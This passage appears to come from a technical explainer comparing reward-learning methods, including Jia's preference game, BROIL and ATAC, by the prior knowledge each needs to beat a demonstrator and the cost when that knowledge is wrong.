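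Jia proves that at least one round produces a policy within ε of optimal after on the order of κ²d²/ε² preferences, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, and κ grows quickly with the largest possible difference in reward between two responses. If that difference is 5, κ is about 150. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, the bound is then more than 200 million preferences, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes that the algorithm solves the game exactly. The practical version only approximates the game, but it outperformed other preference-based methods on five benchmark datasets.

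### What buys the improvement, and what happens if it is wrong

| Method | Standard to beat | Knowledge that allows a lead | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 game | Average of the demonstrations | Features and their signs | A wrong sign can put the learner behind the expert |
| BROIL | Expert, under likely rewards | Distribution over rewards | The learner guards against the wrong rewards |
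| Subdominance | Each demonstration | Cost features and their signs | The learner wins on the listed costs but may fail at the task |
| ATAC | Behaviour policy | Recorded rewards for varied actions | If the learner cannot represent the behaviour policy, it may do much worse |
| Correlated proxies | Reference policy | Correlation with a proxy | A negative correlation turns the lead into a loss |
| Jia's game | Previous policy | Features and preferences | If the true reward is outside the set, a round can make the model worse |

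The signs are the easiest knowledge in the table to obtain, since a designer can often supply them without collecting any data, but they are hard to check afterwards. ATAC's users have a measured return, so they can notice a drop and go back to an earlier policy. In the 2007 game nobody observes the reward, so the learner's calculated lead over the expert will look healthy even when a sign is wrong. A designer could easily test a feature's sign before training by collecting a few preferences between policies that differ mainly on that feature, like fast and erratic driving.
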